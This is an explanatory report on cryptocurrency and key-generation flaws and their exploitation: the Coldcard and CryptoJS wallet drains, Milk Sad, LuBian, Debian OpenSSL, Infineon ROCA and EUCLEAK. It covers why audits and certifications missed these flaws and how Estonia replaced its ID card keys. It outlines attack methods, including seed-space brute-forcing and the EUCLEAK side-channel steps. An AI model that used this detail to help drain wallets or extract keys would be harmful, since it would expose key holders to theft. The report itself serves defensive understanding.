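On 30 July 2026, thieves emptied 1,196 bitcoin addresses in 41 minutes. They took 1,082.65 bitcoin, then worth about $70.2 million, according to figures from Galaxy Research, part of the financial company Galaxy Digital, cited in ThaiCERT's *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft* (2026). Two more waves brought the total to 1,367 bitcoin from 4,585 addresses.

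TRM Labs' *The Largest Hardware Wallet Exploit of 2026* (2026) gives the latest count that includes both coins and addresses, about 1,816 bitcoin, worth $116 million, taken from more than 5,200 addresses. This count repeats Galaxy Research's running tally, so it isn't independent confirmation. Galaxy Research (2026) put the losses near $130 million as of 4 August, which would be about 2,000 bitcoin at that week's prices, but that figure included a fourth wave it described as only "possibly underway".

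There were fewer victims than addresses, because one wallet can have many addresses. TRM Labs reported that the theft emptied roughly 500 wallets in its first 25 minutes. The loss was still very large for a minor product. Roberts (2026), in *Why the latest Bitcoin hack hurt more than most*, put Coldcard's share of the hardware-wallet market at less than 2%.

Galaxy initially suspected a few coordinated thieves, but by 4 August it estimated that at least 15 separate attackers were exploiting the bug. This is plausible because the flaw was public by then, and anyone who could search the phrases could compete for the same coins. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, reported that several developers immediately reproduced the attack with the help of AI models.

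The evidence linking the flaw to the thefts is extensive but mostly circumstantial. Galaxy found the emptied addresses by following a transaction pattern that Block's engineers had identified. More than 200 people who said they were victims contacted Galaxy. One had kept a Coldcard in a bank's safe-deposit box and never connected it to the internet, yet lost 18.25 bitcoin in seven minutes. This loss is much easier to explain if a thief worked out the recovery phrase elsewhere than if someone stole or hacked the device. Coinkite's *Coldcard Security Advisory* (2026) states outright that attackers regenerated private keys from weak phrases, although the company has a strong reason to deny the link.

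There was still no direct proof in early August. eSecurity Planet's *Coldcard RNG Flaw Linked to Suspected $88.6M Bitcoin Theft* noted that researchers hadn't publicly rebuilt a victim's phrase and matched it to an emptied address. Galaxy hadn't confirmed by computation that every address on its list came from a faulty Coldcard.

Thieves therefore very likely exploited the flaw, but the total is less certain. A count based on transaction patterns could include thefts with another cause, or worried owners moving their own coins. It could also miss thefts by attackers whose transactions look different, and thefts from owners who haven't checked their wallets.

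### CryptoJS and the Ill Bloom thefts

Two months before the Coldcard thefts, someone emptied hundreds of unrelated wallets by exploiting a similar flaw. The security firm Coinspect named this flaw Ill Bloom, after "illness blossom", the start of the first weak phrase the faulty generator produces.

The fault was in CryptoJS, a JavaScript library of cryptographic functions. Version 3.1.2-4 introduced a new generator for the library's random data function, `CryptoJS.lib.WordArray.random()`. The generator used a simple method called multiply-with-carry, and nearly every later 3.x version kept it. It took its starting values from `Math.random()`, JavaScript's general-purpose source of random-looking numbers, which isn't meant for secrets.

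According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-71851* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the flaw gave a program that requested 128 bits one of only about 2^39 possible values, and a program that requested 256 bits one of about 2^47. At a million guesses a second, one machine could search the smaller set in six days and the larger in four and a half years. A thousand machines could search the larger set in less than two days.

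A longer recovery phrase therefore added very little security. Going from 12 words to 24 should add 128 bits of entropy, but with this generator it added only about eight.

Version 4.0.0 of CryptoJS fixed the function, but phrases already generated with the old one remained weak. Some of the affected wallet software dates back to 2018. Coinspect traced it by searching GitHub for matching code, following payments on the blockchain, and taking apart closed-source Android apps and browser extensions to see how they made phrases. By August it had confirmed five wallet apps that used the flawed function, according to The Hacker News' *CryptoJS Weak RNG Behind $5.7 Million in Drains* (2026). Splitting savings between two of these apps for safety would have helped little, because an attacker could find both wallets with a single search.

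In July, The Hacker News reported that Coinspect had generated every phrase it believed the weak generator could produce, derived the addresses and looked them up on the blockchain. As of 30 June, the firm had found 2,114 exposed addresses with past activity on five blockchains, including Bitcoin and Ethereum. These addresses held an estimated $12.56 million at their peak in 2022, but most of that value was lost when cryptocurrency prices fell, before the thefts began.

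On 27 May 2026, an attacker took about $3.1 million from 431 of the wallets. More than a third came from one bitcoin address. The researchers recognised a single theft because hundreds of otherwise unconnected wallets sent their balances to the same few addresses within hours. The attacker ignored accounts with less than about $5, but their phrases are just as weak, and any money added later is at risk.

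One owner later lost another $2.1 million. The attacker had already worked out this person's phrase but had left some money on another blockchain. Coinspect noticed the remaining money on 10 June and tried to reach the owner through exchanges that the address had used, but the warning didn't arrive in time. The firm could have computed the private key and moved the money itself, but it decided not to because holding the key no longer proves who owns the money once a phrase is compromised.

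By August, Coinspect estimated that at least $5.7 million had been stolen. This is a small fraction of the Coldcard losses, but the evidence for the cause is stronger. Coinspect worked from the generator to the addresses, so it knows that those wallets had weak phrases, whereas Galaxy worked back from suspicious transactions. Coinspect's figure is probably too low, because the firm has kept finding weak phrases that its first search missed and expects that other apps are affected.

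### Libbitcoin and the Milk Sad thefts

Coinspect modeled the name Ill Bloom on Milk Sad, a 2023 flaw also named after the first words of a weak recovery phrase. Milk Sad affected Libbitcoin Explorer, a command-line tool for working with bitcoin. Its `bx seed` command generated the random data that users turned into recovery phrases.

Version 3 of the tool took this data from the Mersenne Twister, a pseudorandom generator that is popular for simulations but unsuitable for generating secrets. The starting value was a more serious problem than the choice of generator. The code that sets it, quoted by readers in a discussion on Schneier on Security (2023), reads the computer's clock and keeps only 32 bits of the result. Whether a user asked for 128 or 256 bits, the tool could produce at most 2^32 different outputs, about 4.3 billion.

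A thief making a million guesses a second can try all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit clock reading in 72 minutes. If the clock counts in nanoseconds, knowing the day or even the minute when someone made a wallet doesn't narrow the search, because the reading runs through all its values every 4.3 seconds.

Thieves emptied the affected wallets in one sweep in July 2023. A reader on Schneier's site put the losses at $900,000, while The Hacker News wrote that the sweep took millions.

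Libbitcoin's developers disputed that this was a vulnerability. The researchers who discovered the flaw, whose account is copied in Honolulu Bit Devs' *Milk Sad*, understood the developers to think that nobody should ever use `bx seed` for a real wallet and that the documentation made this clear enough. Eric Voskuil, Libbitcoin's author, argued that using the generator for "non-production demo seeding" was fairly obvious. He also objected to relying on a computer's built-in randomness, because software can't create randomness and users can't verify that hardware does.

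Voskuil is right that a good generator is useless without an unpredictable seed, but that is a reason to make users supply their own randomness, for example with dice. The clock is a much worse source than the operating system he distrusted. The researchers rejected the claim that the documentation was sufficient, and they had a good case. The appendix to *Mastering Bitcoin*, a widely read textbook, describes how to make a wallet with this tool, and a warning in the tool's documentation doesn't help someone who copies a command from a book. Blockworks' *Researchers flag security concern for users of certain crypto wallets* quoted the technical writer David Harding, who warned anyone who had followed the appendix that their money was at risk or already stolen. If the tool had required outside randomness, it would have protected these readers as well as users who relied on the documentation.

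Trust Wallet's browser extension also used the Mersenne Twister, so an attacker could search its possible recovery phrases in less than a day. In November 2023, researchers described Randstorm, a flaw in browser code that gave bitcoin wallets poor random numbers between 2011 and 2015.

### LuBian's 127,000 bitcoin

The largest known loss of this kind hit LuBian, a Chinese mining pool (a group of bitcoin miners who combine their computers and share the proceeds). In December 2020, someone moved about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth about $3.5 billion, out of its wallets. That was roughly 70 times as many coins as in the Coldcard thefts. The Milk Sad researchers later linked the wallets to keys from a Mersenne Twister with a 32-bit seed, so an attacker could find the keys by trying at most about 4.3 billion seeds.

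The transfers were visible on the blockchain from the first day, but the theft drew little public attention until the analysis firm Arkham reported it in August 2025. In October 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the government held about 127,271 bitcoin, which analysts traced to the LuBian wallets, and asked a court to let it keep them. The department didn't explain how the government had obtained the keys.

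## Why tests, audits and certification missed the flaws

Debian shipped its faulty generator for about 20 months before anyone reported the flaw. Infineon's prime formula lasted at least five years, and Coldcard's mistake lasted a little over five. The weak generator in CryptoJS was about twelve years old when thieves exploited it in 2026, although a later version of the library had already replaced it. These lifetimes aren't unusual. In the survey of open-source cryptographic libraries by Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, the median flaw was open to attack for just over four years. But Infineon's library had passed demanding security evaluations, and anyone could read the source code containing the other three flaws.

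### Testing the output

Engineers usually test a random number generator by looking for patterns in a long stream of its output. They might check that ones and zeros are equally common, or that runs of identical bits are about as long as chance predicts. The standard test suites need 100 megabytes to a gigabyte of output, according to *From ROCA (Fun & troubles with RSA keypairs) to improved security certification* (Matyáš, 2023), slides by one of the researchers who found the Infineon flaw.

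A good pseudorandom generator passes statistical tests from any seed. If it has only 32,768 possible seeds, it can produce only 32,768 streams. That small number is the defect, but each stream still passes the tests. A tester who examines one stream, however long, cannot tell how many others exist.

Coldcard had two checks, and the wrong generator passed both. Block describes one that rejected any number identical to the one before it. This is a sensible way to detect a stuck hardware generator, but a pseudorandom generator rarely produces the same number twice in a row. The other check required the 32 bytes behind a new recovery phrase to include at least five different values, so a predictable sequence such as 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32 would pass.

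To detect a shortage of seeds, a tester has to restart the generator many times and look for repeats. With S equally likely seeds, it takes about 1.18 × √S restarts to have an even chance of seeing one:

| Generator | Possible seeds | Restarts for an even chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Debian, on one type of machine | 32,768 | 213 |
| One older Coldcard, if only its fast timer varies | 80,000 | 333 |
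| Libbitcoin Explorer | 2^32 | 77,000 |
| CryptoJS, for a 12-word phrase | 2^39 | 870,000 |
| A sound 128-bit generator | 2^128 | 2 × 10^19 |

A patient person could do the first two, and a program could do the next two, but the restarts have to resemble what real users do. Debian numbered its processes in order, so someone who made keys one after another on a single machine would get a new process number each time and might not see a repeated key until the numbering wrapped round. Freshly installed machines that all ran the same setup script could produce matching keys almost at once.

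Restarting Infineon's chips any feasible number of times and checking for repeated primes would not have revealed the flaw. Even for 512-bit keys, each prime had about 99 bits of entropy, which allows too many possibilities for repeats to appear.

An evaluator could have detected the flaw by dividing the moduli of ten finished keys by 11. An Infineon modulus always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10, while an ordinary modulus does so only a fifth of the time. Ten ordinary keys would all do so about once in ten million attempts. This test is easier to think of in hindsight, since there are endless patterns to look for. But anyone who knew that the library built its primes to avoid small factors had a good reason to check the remainders.

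### What the certificates covered

Buyers rely on security certificates for things they can't check themselves. Nemec and colleagues found the flawed library in products certified under both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, and EMVCo, which manages the standard for chip-based bank cards, had approved it too. The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, certified one Infineon chip with the same version of the RSA library in 2012, 2015 and 2017. The researchers believe this version contained the flaw. The public sec-certs database entry *Infineon Security Controller M7892 B11* gives the 2015 level as EAL6+, near the top of a scale from 1 to 7, and the 2017 level was the same.

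BSI (2017) describes an assessment of the chip's hardware random generator under special German rules. It also lists the RSA library's defences against attackers who measure the chip's power use or deliberately cause calculation errors. The evaluators repeated the developer's tests, added their own, tried to break in, and concluded that the chip could resist attackers with "high attack potential". However, the BSI wrote that "the strength of the cryptographic algorithms was not rated", citing the law under which it issues certificates.

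Matyáš divides the process into stages: the chip draws random numbers, turns them into primes, makes a key from the primes and uses the key. Certification seems to have covered the random numbers and the use of the private key, but it left out how the chip turned the numbers into primes, which is where Infineon went wrong.

*ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a commentary from the security company RSA, argued that nobody who understood certification should have been shocked, because a certificate applies only to a stated "target of evaluation" and evaluators don't examine anything outside it. This limit doesn't explain the Infineon case well, because the target included Infineon's RSA library, and the BSI put the library's version number in the certificate's title. The evaluators concentrated on whether the chip protected its keys and didn't establish whether the keys were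 hard to guess.

According to Nemec and colleagues, FIPS 140-2 and other standards require that, for a prime p, p − 1 and p + 1 each have a large factor. But an evaluator can apply this rule to one prime at a time, and a prime can pass and still belong to the tiny set that Infineon's formula produces.

Accounts differ on whether evaluators saw the library's source code. Nemec and colleagues wrote that Infineon supplied the library for certification only in compiled form. But Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, a report on a later flaw in Infineon's chips, wrote that evaluation laboratories do have access to the source code. Both could be right if the chip's evaluators saw the source code but the laboratories that tested cards built on the chip received only the compiled version, as Infineon's customers did.

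The BSI issued the 2017 certificate on 5 September, the day Estonia publicly announced a problem with its identity cards. The researchers had told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February, but the chapter on the results doesn't mention it. The evaluators reused some results from the previous round and concentrated on a newly added library for other ciphers and on "adjustments regarding crypto security functionality". Customers had to follow security guidelines that Infineon had revised in June, which may have included an instruction to avoid the fast method. So the evaluators may have known about the problem, but a buyer who looked only at the certificate would have seen a pass, valid until September 2022.

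Even after the flaw became known, it was hard to tell which certified products might contain it. An Austrian incident report named two affected certificates. According to Matyáš's slides, following references to and from those two led to 127 certificates, while a search for the library's version number found 282.

### EUCLEAK and the 80 evaluations

A gap in what evaluators examined can explain why they missed the Infineon RSA flaw, but not why they missed EUCLEAK, a side channel in the part of Infineon's library that makes ECDSA signatures. Evaluators of security chips specifically test for side channels. Roche, whose company NinjaLab disclosed the flaw in September 2024, estimates that it went undetected from 2010 to 2024 through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, most of them at the highest level of attack testing.

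The attack works as follows:

1. To sign a message, the chip picks a nonce k and calculates its inverse, k⁻¹.
2. Infineon's library finds k⁻¹ with an extended form of Euclid's method of repeated division. Some steps take longer than others, depending on the numbers involved.
3. The chip first multiplies k by a random number, called a mask, so the timings reveal only the product. But the mask was short enough to find by trial and error.
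4. The attacker holds a probe near the chip, records its electromagnetic signals and measures how long each step takes. From the timings the attacker works out the masked nonce, then k, and then the private key.

An attacker must have the device for a few minutes, open its case, and use about €10,000 of equipment. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, which people use to log in to websites. All YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7 are vulnerable. As far as Roche knows, so is every Infineon security chip that uses the company's library. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that some BSI-certified products apparently had the flaw and needed new certificates with updated software.

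EUCLEAK is much less serious for users than the RSA flaw, which let an attacker work out a private key from the public key without touching the device. Roche recommends that people keep using the affected devices, because they still protect against fake login pages. But EUCLEAK is stronger evidence against the evaluations, because the evaluators were looking for this kind of flaw and missed it.

The 80 evaluations probably missed the flaw partly because far fewer than 80 were independent. Many covered new versions of the same chip, and the BSI's 2017 report shows that evaluators could reuse earlier results. If the first team accepted the routine for calculating k⁻¹, later teams had less reason to examine it.

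Experts also thought the method was safe. Roche quotes an earlier academic paper which noted that another library used Euclid's method to protect against side channels, and that nobody had published an attack on it. An evaluator who checked for known attacks would have had none to try against this method.

It was also hard to turn the flaw into an attack. Roche's first clue, that the time the chip took to calculate k⁻¹ varied between signatures, was fairly plain. But the project took two years, with long breaks, and Roche abandoned it in the summer of 2023 before resuming in early 2024. A commercial laboratory with a deadline might well have stopped earlier, but it could still have reported the varying times as a warning sign, because a careful design avoids them in such a sensitive calculation.

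### Public code and an early sighting

The source code for Debian's OpenSSL, CryptoJS and Coldcard was public the whole time, though WuBlockchain points out in *Coldcard's Five-Year Vulnerability* that restrictions in Coldcard's licence keep it from being open source in the usual sense.

Two of these flaws were hard to see from within a single project. OpenSSL's developers couldn't have found Debian's mistake by reading their own code, because it existed only in Debian's copy. Coldcard's problem involved a setting chosen by Coinkite, a faulty check in libngu and a spare generator in MicroPython. Coinkite says its existing review correctly confirmed that the finished firmware contained the code for the hardware generator. The review didn't check whether the wallet code called it.

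The flaw in CryptoJS was more ordinary. Anyone who read the function and knew that `Math.random()` is unsuitable for secrets could have spotted the problem, and the library's developers eventually replaced `Math.random()`.

Public code was much more useful once people had a reason to examine it. Block's engineers noticed reports of the Coldcard thefts on 30 July 2026, found the cause and published it the same day. The researchers who studied Infineon's chips couldn't read the code and had to work backwards from millions of keys. Matyáš argues that certification rewards this secrecy to some extent. More openness would probably have helped in Infineon's case, because a cryptographer who saw the formula for the primes could have asked how many it could produce. But Coldcard's code was public for five years without anyone reporting its serious flaw.

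People can also see the effects of a flaw without recognising it. Finnie's *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) describes a case from nearly a year before Debian's announcement. In 2007 Finnie worked for a marketing company that hosted websites on virtual machines, and set up each new machine with the same script. A few months after Debian's April release, Finnie noticed that more than half of the machines running it had the same SSH key, and that smaller groups shared other keys.

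The repeated key was nearly conclusive evidence of a flaw, because sound generators never produce the same key twice in practice. But Finnie couldn't reproduce the problem. The script installed the SSH server soon after a machine first started, when every machine had run the same number of processes, so the process number was usually the same. Anything he did to investigate, such as looking around the system first or adding debugging commands to the script, used up process numbers and changed the key.

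Finnie eventually gave up and replaced the duplicate keys. The replacements came from the same generator and would have been just as weak, but they no longer matched one another, which removed the only visible symptom. Finnie didn't report the problem because its cause and implications weren't clear, and wrote 16 years later of "still kicking myself".

### Asking an AI model to look

A few weeks before the thefts, Coinkite had also used what it called "one of the best available AI models" to check its code for security problems. The model didn't find this bug or anything else serious.

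AI appeared to do much better after the disclosure. WuBlockchain describes a Reddit user who gave the code to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with little more than an instruction to check for vulnerabilities. According to this user, Claude Code found the faulty generator in about eight minutes, and the model GLM-5.2 found it in about 20 minutes without internet access.

These tests were much easier than the one Coinkite's model failed, because the user already knew the answer. By 1 August, anyone could study the flaw in published attack code, such as the educational example in AkitaOnRails' *Exploiting Coinkite's RNG Egregious Problem* (2026).

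Someone who knows that a flaw exists can choose the right version of the code, include the right outside libraries and keep going until the model's output mentions the random number generator. They can also pick the correct warning out of a list of false alarms. WuBlockchain notes that the user didn't fully disclose the code versions, the model settings or proof that the second model was offline.

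People are also more likely to post a success than a failure. Suppose a model finds this bug in one attempt out of ten. If 30 people each try it once after the disclosure, there is a 96% chance that at least one will succeed. A company that tries once beforehand has a 90% chance of missing it. The same model could therefore miss the bug before the disclosure and find it afterwards.

Human experts have the same advantage when they know there is a flaw to find, as Bernstein and Lange did when they rebuilt the attack on Infineon's keys.

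For similar reasons, Coinkite's failure is weak evidence against AI review. The company didn't name the model or describe the instructions it gave. If it supplied its own code without MicroPython, the model could not have identified which generator the wallet was using. A fair test would give models many programs, some with undisclosed flaws and some without, and count both the flaws found and the false alarms.

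Coinkite also wrote that it had to assume someone had used AI to find the bug in its public code. This is plausible, but WuBlockchain found no evidence for it, and a person could have found the bug by reading the code.

### What did find the flaws

The Infineon flaw came to light because a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic compared enormous numbers of keys. In 2014 the group wanted to know how smartcards generate RSA keys, but manufacturers wouldn't share detailed specifications without a confidentiality agreement. According to Matyáš, the group decided to generate keys with the cards in its laboratory and a collection of open-source libraries, then look for differences.

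The 2016 study by Švenda, Nemec and colleagues analyzed 60 million key pairs from 38 cards and libraries. These sources fell into 13 groups that the researchers could distinguish using only public keys. Their method identified the correct group 40% of the time on average from one key, and 85% of the time from ten keys from the same source. Unusual remainders in the data later led the researchers to a catastrophic flaw, though they hadn't been looking specifically for one.

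Testing the finished keys succeeded where certification failed because it showed the combined effect of every earlier step. It also caught keys that had been generated in the wrong place. Estonian identity cards are designed to generate their private keys on the chip, so that no copy exists elsewhere. In 2018 Arnis Paršovs noticed that some of the public keys had leading digits that the chip never produces. Someone had generated those keys outside the cards and loaded them in.

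Examining public keys and addresses does not reveal every flaw. Infineon's formula left a pattern in the public key, but wallet software hashes its secrets several times before producing an address. The hashing removes any such pattern, so a researcher comparing addresses would notice only exact duplicates.

Once a flaw is known, owners can check their keys for it. Nemec and colleagues released programs and a website that test a public key for Infineon's fingerprint. They advised owners to generate a new key on the device and test that, because the chip model alone didn't show whether the device was affected. They allowed others to build the test into their tools, and Matyáš lists Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, among those that adopted it. A free tool called badkeys checks for several known flaws at once, including Debian's and Infineon's. These checkers can catch known flaws,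 but a key that passes may still have one that nobody has discovered.

Coldcard needed a check earlier in the process, and Coinkite has added one that runs whenever it builds the firmware. The check stops the build unless the function `rng_get` comes from the company's own hardware version, or if MicroPython's spare generator supplies any functions at all. This should prevent the same accident, though a different mistake could still get past it.

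A broader test is to control the source of randomness and see how the output changes. Coinkite designed Coldcard to make recovery phrases from the hardware generator alone. If a tester had made that generator return the same numbers every time, the phrases should have been identical, and any variation would have shown that the randomness came from somewhere else. The reverse test, keeping the process number fixed and giving OpenSSL different random data each time, would have caught Debian's mistake because the key would never have changed.

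## Replacing weak keys after disclosure, including Estonia's identity cards

A software update can repair a faulty key generator in minutes, but it does not change the keys already generated, which stay weak. In Debian's case, according to Yilek and colleagues, patching a server protected it only against "a small, less important class of attacks", those on random numbers generated after the patch.

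The owner of a weak key still has to do the following:

1. Find every copy, including copies on machines that never ran the faulty software.
2. Generate a new key pair with a sound generator. If the key lives in a chip, the chip may need new software first.
3. Get a certificate for the new public key, or deliver the new key to everyone who relied on the old one.
4. Have the certificate authority revoke the old certificate. This helps only if other people's software checks for revocations.
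5. Deal with the past. An eavesdropper may have recorded messages that the old key can decrypt, and a forger who has the old private key can sign a document and date it years back.

Owners can't do all of this alone, because certificate authorities, browser makers and anyone who stored the old public key also have to act.

### How slowly websites replaced their Debian keys

Yilek and colleagues surveyed servers daily for 173 days, using their public keys to see which owners had replaced weak ones. Of the 751 servers with weak certificates, 507 switched to a sound key, 206 still had a weak one on the last day, and 38 had stopped responding. The researchers reported that 30% stayed weak, which lies between the 27% found by counting only the 206 and the 32% found by also counting the unresponsive servers.

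Earlier studies of ordinary security flaws found that administrators typically patched half of the vulnerable machines within 10 to 20 days and then almost stopped. But owners of the weak Debian keys replaced them at an increasing pace for about six weeks, and many were still replacing keys after five months.

Some of the late replacements were probably routine. Websites had to renew their certificates every year or two, and 34% of all the servers in the survey changed theirs during the same period. A site that had installed the repaired OpenSSL could get a sound key at its next renewal even if nobody there had heard of the flaw. But when the researchers excluded certificates that were close to expiring, they still saw many replacements after day 75.

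They also suggest that waiting may have been rational. An attacker who exploits an ordinary flaw takes over the machine, and the danger is greatest just after the announcement. A weak key exposes a little more traffic each day it is used. A new certificate also did little to prevent impersonation, since many browsers would still accept the old one. These reasons may explain the delays, but they don't justify months of waiting, because eavesdroppers could keep reading new traffic on servers that used the simple mode of SSL until the keys were replaced.

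Owners replaced weak certificates that appeared on several servers, often a sign of a large service, at 1.8 times the rate of other weak certificates. They replaced self-signed certificates, which no authority vouches for, at only 0.4 times the rate of those from large authorities. Owners of 2,048-bit keys, which were unusual in 2008, also acted faster than owners of 1,024-bit keys. These comparisons rest on a few hundred weak certificates, and the list of servers came from the traffic of one American university.

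Certificate authorities were well placed to stop weak keys, because an owner has to submit the public key to get a certificate and the authority can look it up in a list of weak keys. The large authorities tried to do this, but the survey found 24 cases in which an authority issued a new certificate for the same weak key, including eight in which the owner had moved to a different authority. In five more cases, an authority certified a replacement key that was also weak. Yilek and colleagues concluded that the authorities either didn't always check or missed some of the weak keys.

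One site changed its certificate 55 times during the survey, and the first ten certificates were all weak. Another 22 servers went from a sound key to a weak one.

### Debian keys that people still use

In 2013, five years after the announcement, a scan of the internet found Debian's weak keys on 31,111 SSH servers, or 0.34% of those with RSA keys, according to Heninger. The 1.5% found in 2008 was for web servers, so the two figures aren't comparable. An SSH server's key usually has no expiry date, so routine renewal doesn't remove it. Replacing it also triggers a security warning for everyone who has logged in before, which gives administrators a reason to keep the old key.

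DKIM is a system in which a company's mail server signs outgoing email and the company publishes the matching public key in its internet address records. In *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, Hanno Böck (2024) reports finding weak Debian keys in 855 (0.24%) of the 355,055 DKIM records with RSA keys that he collected from the million most popular web domains. Anyone could look up the matching private keys and send email that passed as genuine.

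The 855 records contained only 22 different keys. One key appeared in 777 of the records, and most of those pointed to one company, Cakemail. Böck wrote to Cakemail's listed address for security reports, but the message bounced. The company apparently replaced the key later, perhaps because its customers complained.

The DKIM standard appeared in 2007, in the middle of the 20 months when Debian's generator was broken, and it doesn't require anyone to change keys. Böck guesses that many companies set up their records that year and never changed them, which would explain how the weak keys survived.

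Some owners didn't understand that an unused weak key is still dangerous. The security team at Seznam, a Czech search engine and email provider, rejected the report because Seznam wasn't using the key to sign anything. But a receiving server accepts any key still in the sender's published records, so a forger could have used it. Entrust, a certificate authority, also had a weak key in its records. When Böck used it to sign a forged test email, Gmail displayed Entrust's logo beside the message.

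Website certificates are safer in this respect because the authorities that issue them must revoke keys they know to be compromised. A service that stores its users' public keys can also revoke weak ones without waiting for the users to act, as GitHub did with weakly generated SSH keys (Böck, 2024, *badkeys*). DKIM has no issuing authority, and each company controls its own DKIM records, so nobody else can revoke its weak keys.

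### Estonia keeps its cards working

Estonia had to replace keys inside chips that about half its population carried. The Estonian identity card holds one key for logging in to services and another for signatures that are legally equal to handwritten ones. According to *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis based on interviews with 41 Estonian experts, revoking the affected certificates at once would have disrupted health records, tax services, financial transactions and the system that government offices use to exchange documents.

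The researchers who found the flaw in Infineon's library warned Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) on 30 August 2017. *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card* (Schneier, 2017) quotes the first official notice, which gave the number of affected cards as almost 750,000, all issued since 16 October 2014. Later official counts were 760,000 and 800,000. Older cards had a different chip and were not affected.

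The government told the public about the flaw on 5 September but left the cards working. EDRi's *Estonian eID article* (2017), a timeline by a European digital-rights group, reports that RIA described "a possible vulnerability" and said the risk did not justify cancelling the cards. Another official called the risk theoretical and said there was no evidence of misuse. Schneier guessed that the problem was worse than politicians were admitting.

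Calling the risk "theoretical" was misleading, because the researchers already had a working attack. The lack of evidence of an attack was weak reassurance, since factoring a key leaves no trace. But the government had a good reason to keep the cards working, because it had no replacement keys ready. Suspending the certificates in September would have left people unable to use their cards online for weeks.

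Estonia closed the public directory of cardholders' certificates. University of Tartu's *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2022), a set of course notes, explains that this made it harder for an attacker to collect the keys in bulk but didn't protect them. An attacker who had already copied the directory, or had received a document signed by the intended victim, still had the public key needed for the attack.

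The National Electoral Committee also decided to go ahead with online voting in the local elections of 15 October. Someone who had factored a voter's key could in principle have voted in that person's name. Large-scale fraud was very unlikely, however, because each key had to be factored separately. The researchers put the average time at about 70 years on one processor core, so breaking 1,000 keys in the 40 days between the public announcement and the election would have required more than 600,000 cores. Forging a handful of votes in a close local race would have been much more feasible, at about $20,000 per key.

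When the researchers published a summary in October, the police, who issue the cards, still saw no reason to suspend or revoke any certificates. RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* reported a plan to start updating cards in November, and said that RIA had sent test cards to online services so they could check their systems.

The full paper came out on 30 October. On 2 November the cabinet met for more than five hours and agreed to suspend the certificates from midnight the next day, according to *Government to suspend ID card certificates with security risk at midnight*, from Estonian public broadcaster ERR News. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas called it "the only conceivable decision". ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* quotes him as saying that the government knew of no identity theft but that the threat had become real.

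### New keys for the same cards

By then Estonia had a way to replace the keys without replacing the cards. Cybernetica, an Estonian security company that worked on the solution, estimated that issuing new cards would have taken at least a year. The state would have had to choose a chip, write and test its software, get it certified and buy the cards before a limited number of police offices could start handing them out.

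The team also considered keeping RSA but ruled it out. The chip couldn't generate 3,072-bit keys, which the researchers considered safer. Generating keys on a computer and copying them to the cards would have broken the rule that a private key for legally binding signatures must never exist outside the card.

The chip also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, which the flaw didn't affect. An elliptic-curve private key is a random number within a certain range, so the chip generates it without finding primes or using Infineon's formula. Of the curves available on the chip, the team chose P-384 because operating systems and other software supported it best.

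Card owners could renew at home with a card reader and an internet connection. The update replaced part of the card's software, made the chip generate new keys and requested certificates for them from the certificate authority. Estonia had this system only because of two unrelated problems. It had introduced remote updates in March 2016, when it learned that future versions of Google's Chrome browser would reject its certificates because one bit was wrongly encoded. It used them again in 2017 to replace certificates that relied on an outdated hash function.

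Estonia's ability to suspend certificates was also important, because a suspended certificate stops working but the owner can still update the card. Earlier in 2017, the state had instead revoked the certificates of people who missed the deadline for replacing an outdated hash function, and those people needed new cards.

ERR News' *Ratas* reported that about 180,000 people had renewed their certificates by the Thursday after the suspension, roughly 144,500 of them remotely. The 180,000 renewals covered less than a quarter of the affected cards. Cybernetica identified distribution as the main weak point, because the update system wasn't built for so many cards at once. Owners who had not updated by 31 March 2018 could no longer use their cards electronically.

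Much of the other software that worked with the cards had to change too. Developers updated the card drivers, built a new way to encrypt files, and found several services designed on the assumption that every card used RSA. The work was easier because Mobile-ID, the phone-based alternative, had switched to elliptic curves some years earlier.

Mobile-ID keeps its keys on a special SIM card that the Infineon flaw didn't affect, so its users could keep logging in and signing throughout the suspension. But they needed a contract with a mobile operator, some services accepted only the identity card, and Mobile-ID couldn't encrypt files. By 2024 the country relied less on the card alone. Biometric Update's *Estonia navigates future of ID cards, digital identity and digital wallets* reports about 244,000 users of Mobile-ID and nearly 700,000 of Smart-ID, a newer phone app, in a population of 1.3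 million.

RIA acknowledged in its review of the crisis, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), that the damage would have been much worse if the card's software hadn't included several cryptographic libraries. But the new keys still depended on an Infineon chip. If the cards used Infineon's own elliptic-curve code, they probably also had the less serious EUCLEAK flaw.

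### Old signatures and encrypted files

Even after a cardholder gets a new key, it can be unclear whether a document signed with the old key is genuine, because someone who factors the old key in 2020 can use it to sign a contract dated 2016.

Estonia's signature system has a defence against backdated forgeries. When a person signs a document, the software checks with the certificate authority whether the certificate is currently valid and stores the authority's signed and dated response in the file. The authority records every response in a log in which each entry depends on the ones before it. It regularly publishes in the newspaper *Postimees* a short value computed from the log, so even the authority can't add a backdated entry without someone noticing. A forger with a factored key could produce the signature but couldn't get a confirmation dated 2016. Under Estonian law, signatures made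 while a certificate is suspended are invalid.

Cybernetica argues that the time-stamps preserved the authenticity of earlier documents, because they prove that the signatures were made before information about the flaw was available. But if someone had already discovered the flaw in secret, a forged signature from early 2017 would carry a genuine confirmation and look the same as a real one.

In 2019, researchers at the University of Tartu found that someone could replace the confirmation in a signed file with a newer one. A signature made while the certificate was suspended could then appear valid if the certificate had since been reactivated. This wouldn't help someone who had factored an Infineon key, because they would need an older date.

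Replacing a weak key does not protect files already encrypted with it. The Estonian card's login key also decrypts files, so anyone who intercepted an encrypted file before the update could keep it, factor the old key and read it. The owner permanently loses access to such files when the update replaces the key. The University of Tartu already advised against using the card for long-term storage, because losing or breaking the card also makes the files unreadable for good.

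### The dispute with the card maker

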